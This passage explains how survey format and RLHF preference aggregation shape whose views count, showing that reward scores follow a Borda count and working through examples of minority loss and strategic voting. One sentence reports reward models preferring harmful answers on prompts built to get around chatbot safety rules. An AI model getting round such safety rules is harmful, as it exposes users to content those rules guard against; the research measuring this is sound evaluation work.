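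Claude put each person's main hope into a single category but could record several concerns. "Learning and growth" was the main hope of only 8.4% of people, although 33% mentioned learning as a benefit somewhere in the interview. "Time freedom" was the main hope of 11.1%, although half mentioned saving time. The main-hope figures therefore greatly understate how many people care about each thing.

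The interview format had a large effect too. At about the same time, Anthropic (2026) commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans, who chose their worries from a list of 20 possible harms instead of answering in their own words.

| Who answered, and how | Worried about jobs |
|---|---|
| Claude users in North America, interview (jobs and the economy) | 25% |
| Americans who use AI at work every day, list | 54% |
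| All Americans surveyed, list | 64% |

Claude users are more enthusiastic about AI than most people, but that can't explain the whole gap. Even people who use AI daily at work were twice as likely to choose job loss from a list as Claude users were to raise it themselves. Most of the difference probably comes from the list, which reminds people of worries they wouldn't have thought to mention. Interviewees also described their hopes first.

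The same must be true of consultations and reviews. If 25 of 100 residents mention traffic, a summary can report that 25 did, but not that the other 75 don't mind the traffic.

### When training works like an election

Written rules aren't the only way that people's preferences enter a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), many people compare pairs of answers, and software learns to give each answer a score, u, that predicts their choices. Training then steers the model towards answers with high scores. The standard formula for the chance that people prefer answer a to answer b is:

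P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

The software usually doesn't know who made which comparison, so it fits one set of scores to everybody. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that these scores put the answers in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. They define it for a set of answers 𝒜 as follows, where p(a,b) is the share of comparisons in which people choose a over b:

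BC(a) = (1/|𝒜|) Σ_b p(a,b)

The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly at random. In an ordinary election with three candidates, the Borda count gives two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for third. Suppose that 60 people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 people rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
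| A | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 |

B beats A by 140 points to 120, even though a majority prefers A to B. Everybody prefers B to C, while only 60% prefer A to C, and the software can fit its scores to both results only by scoring B above A.

B's win may be reasonable, since 40 people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. But B wins only because C is also an option. If people compared just A and B, A would win by 60 to 40. Whoever picks the answers to compare can therefore change the outcome without changing anyone's opinion, much as whoever sets the themes can change a summary.

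In other cases the minority loses badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to each of 80 students and +20 to each of the other 20. Including it gives an average benefit of 3.2 per student, but the answer that includes it loses by 80 votes to 20 to one that leaves it out, because a comparison records which answer people prefer, not how strongly they prefer it. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. The ten customers with overheating speakers would have the same problem if shoppers voted on which sentence of a summary was more useful.

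People can also gain by misreporting their preferences in a Borda count. In the example with 60 and 40 people, suppose that 21 of the 60 pretend to like C better than B. B then drops to 119 points, C rises to 61, and A wins with 120. Unlike fake reviewers, these people are real and entitled to take part, so an identity check wouldn't stop them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the software estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. A wide range is a sign that people disagree. They tested this on data in which some people had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. A standard scoring model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety rules. One version of their method, using the low end of each range, reduced this to 13% but lost two percentage points of accuracy on ordinary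 requests. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues that comparing two answers at a time isn't enough to deal with hidden differences between people, and that training needs comparisons of three.

A company that detects a disagreement still has to decide how to handle it. Using the low end of the range favours answers that nobody strongly dislikes, so in the example it would choose B again. The company could instead give A to the 60 people and B to the 40. OpenAI similarly suggests that future work could define several sets of default behaviour for people with different values.
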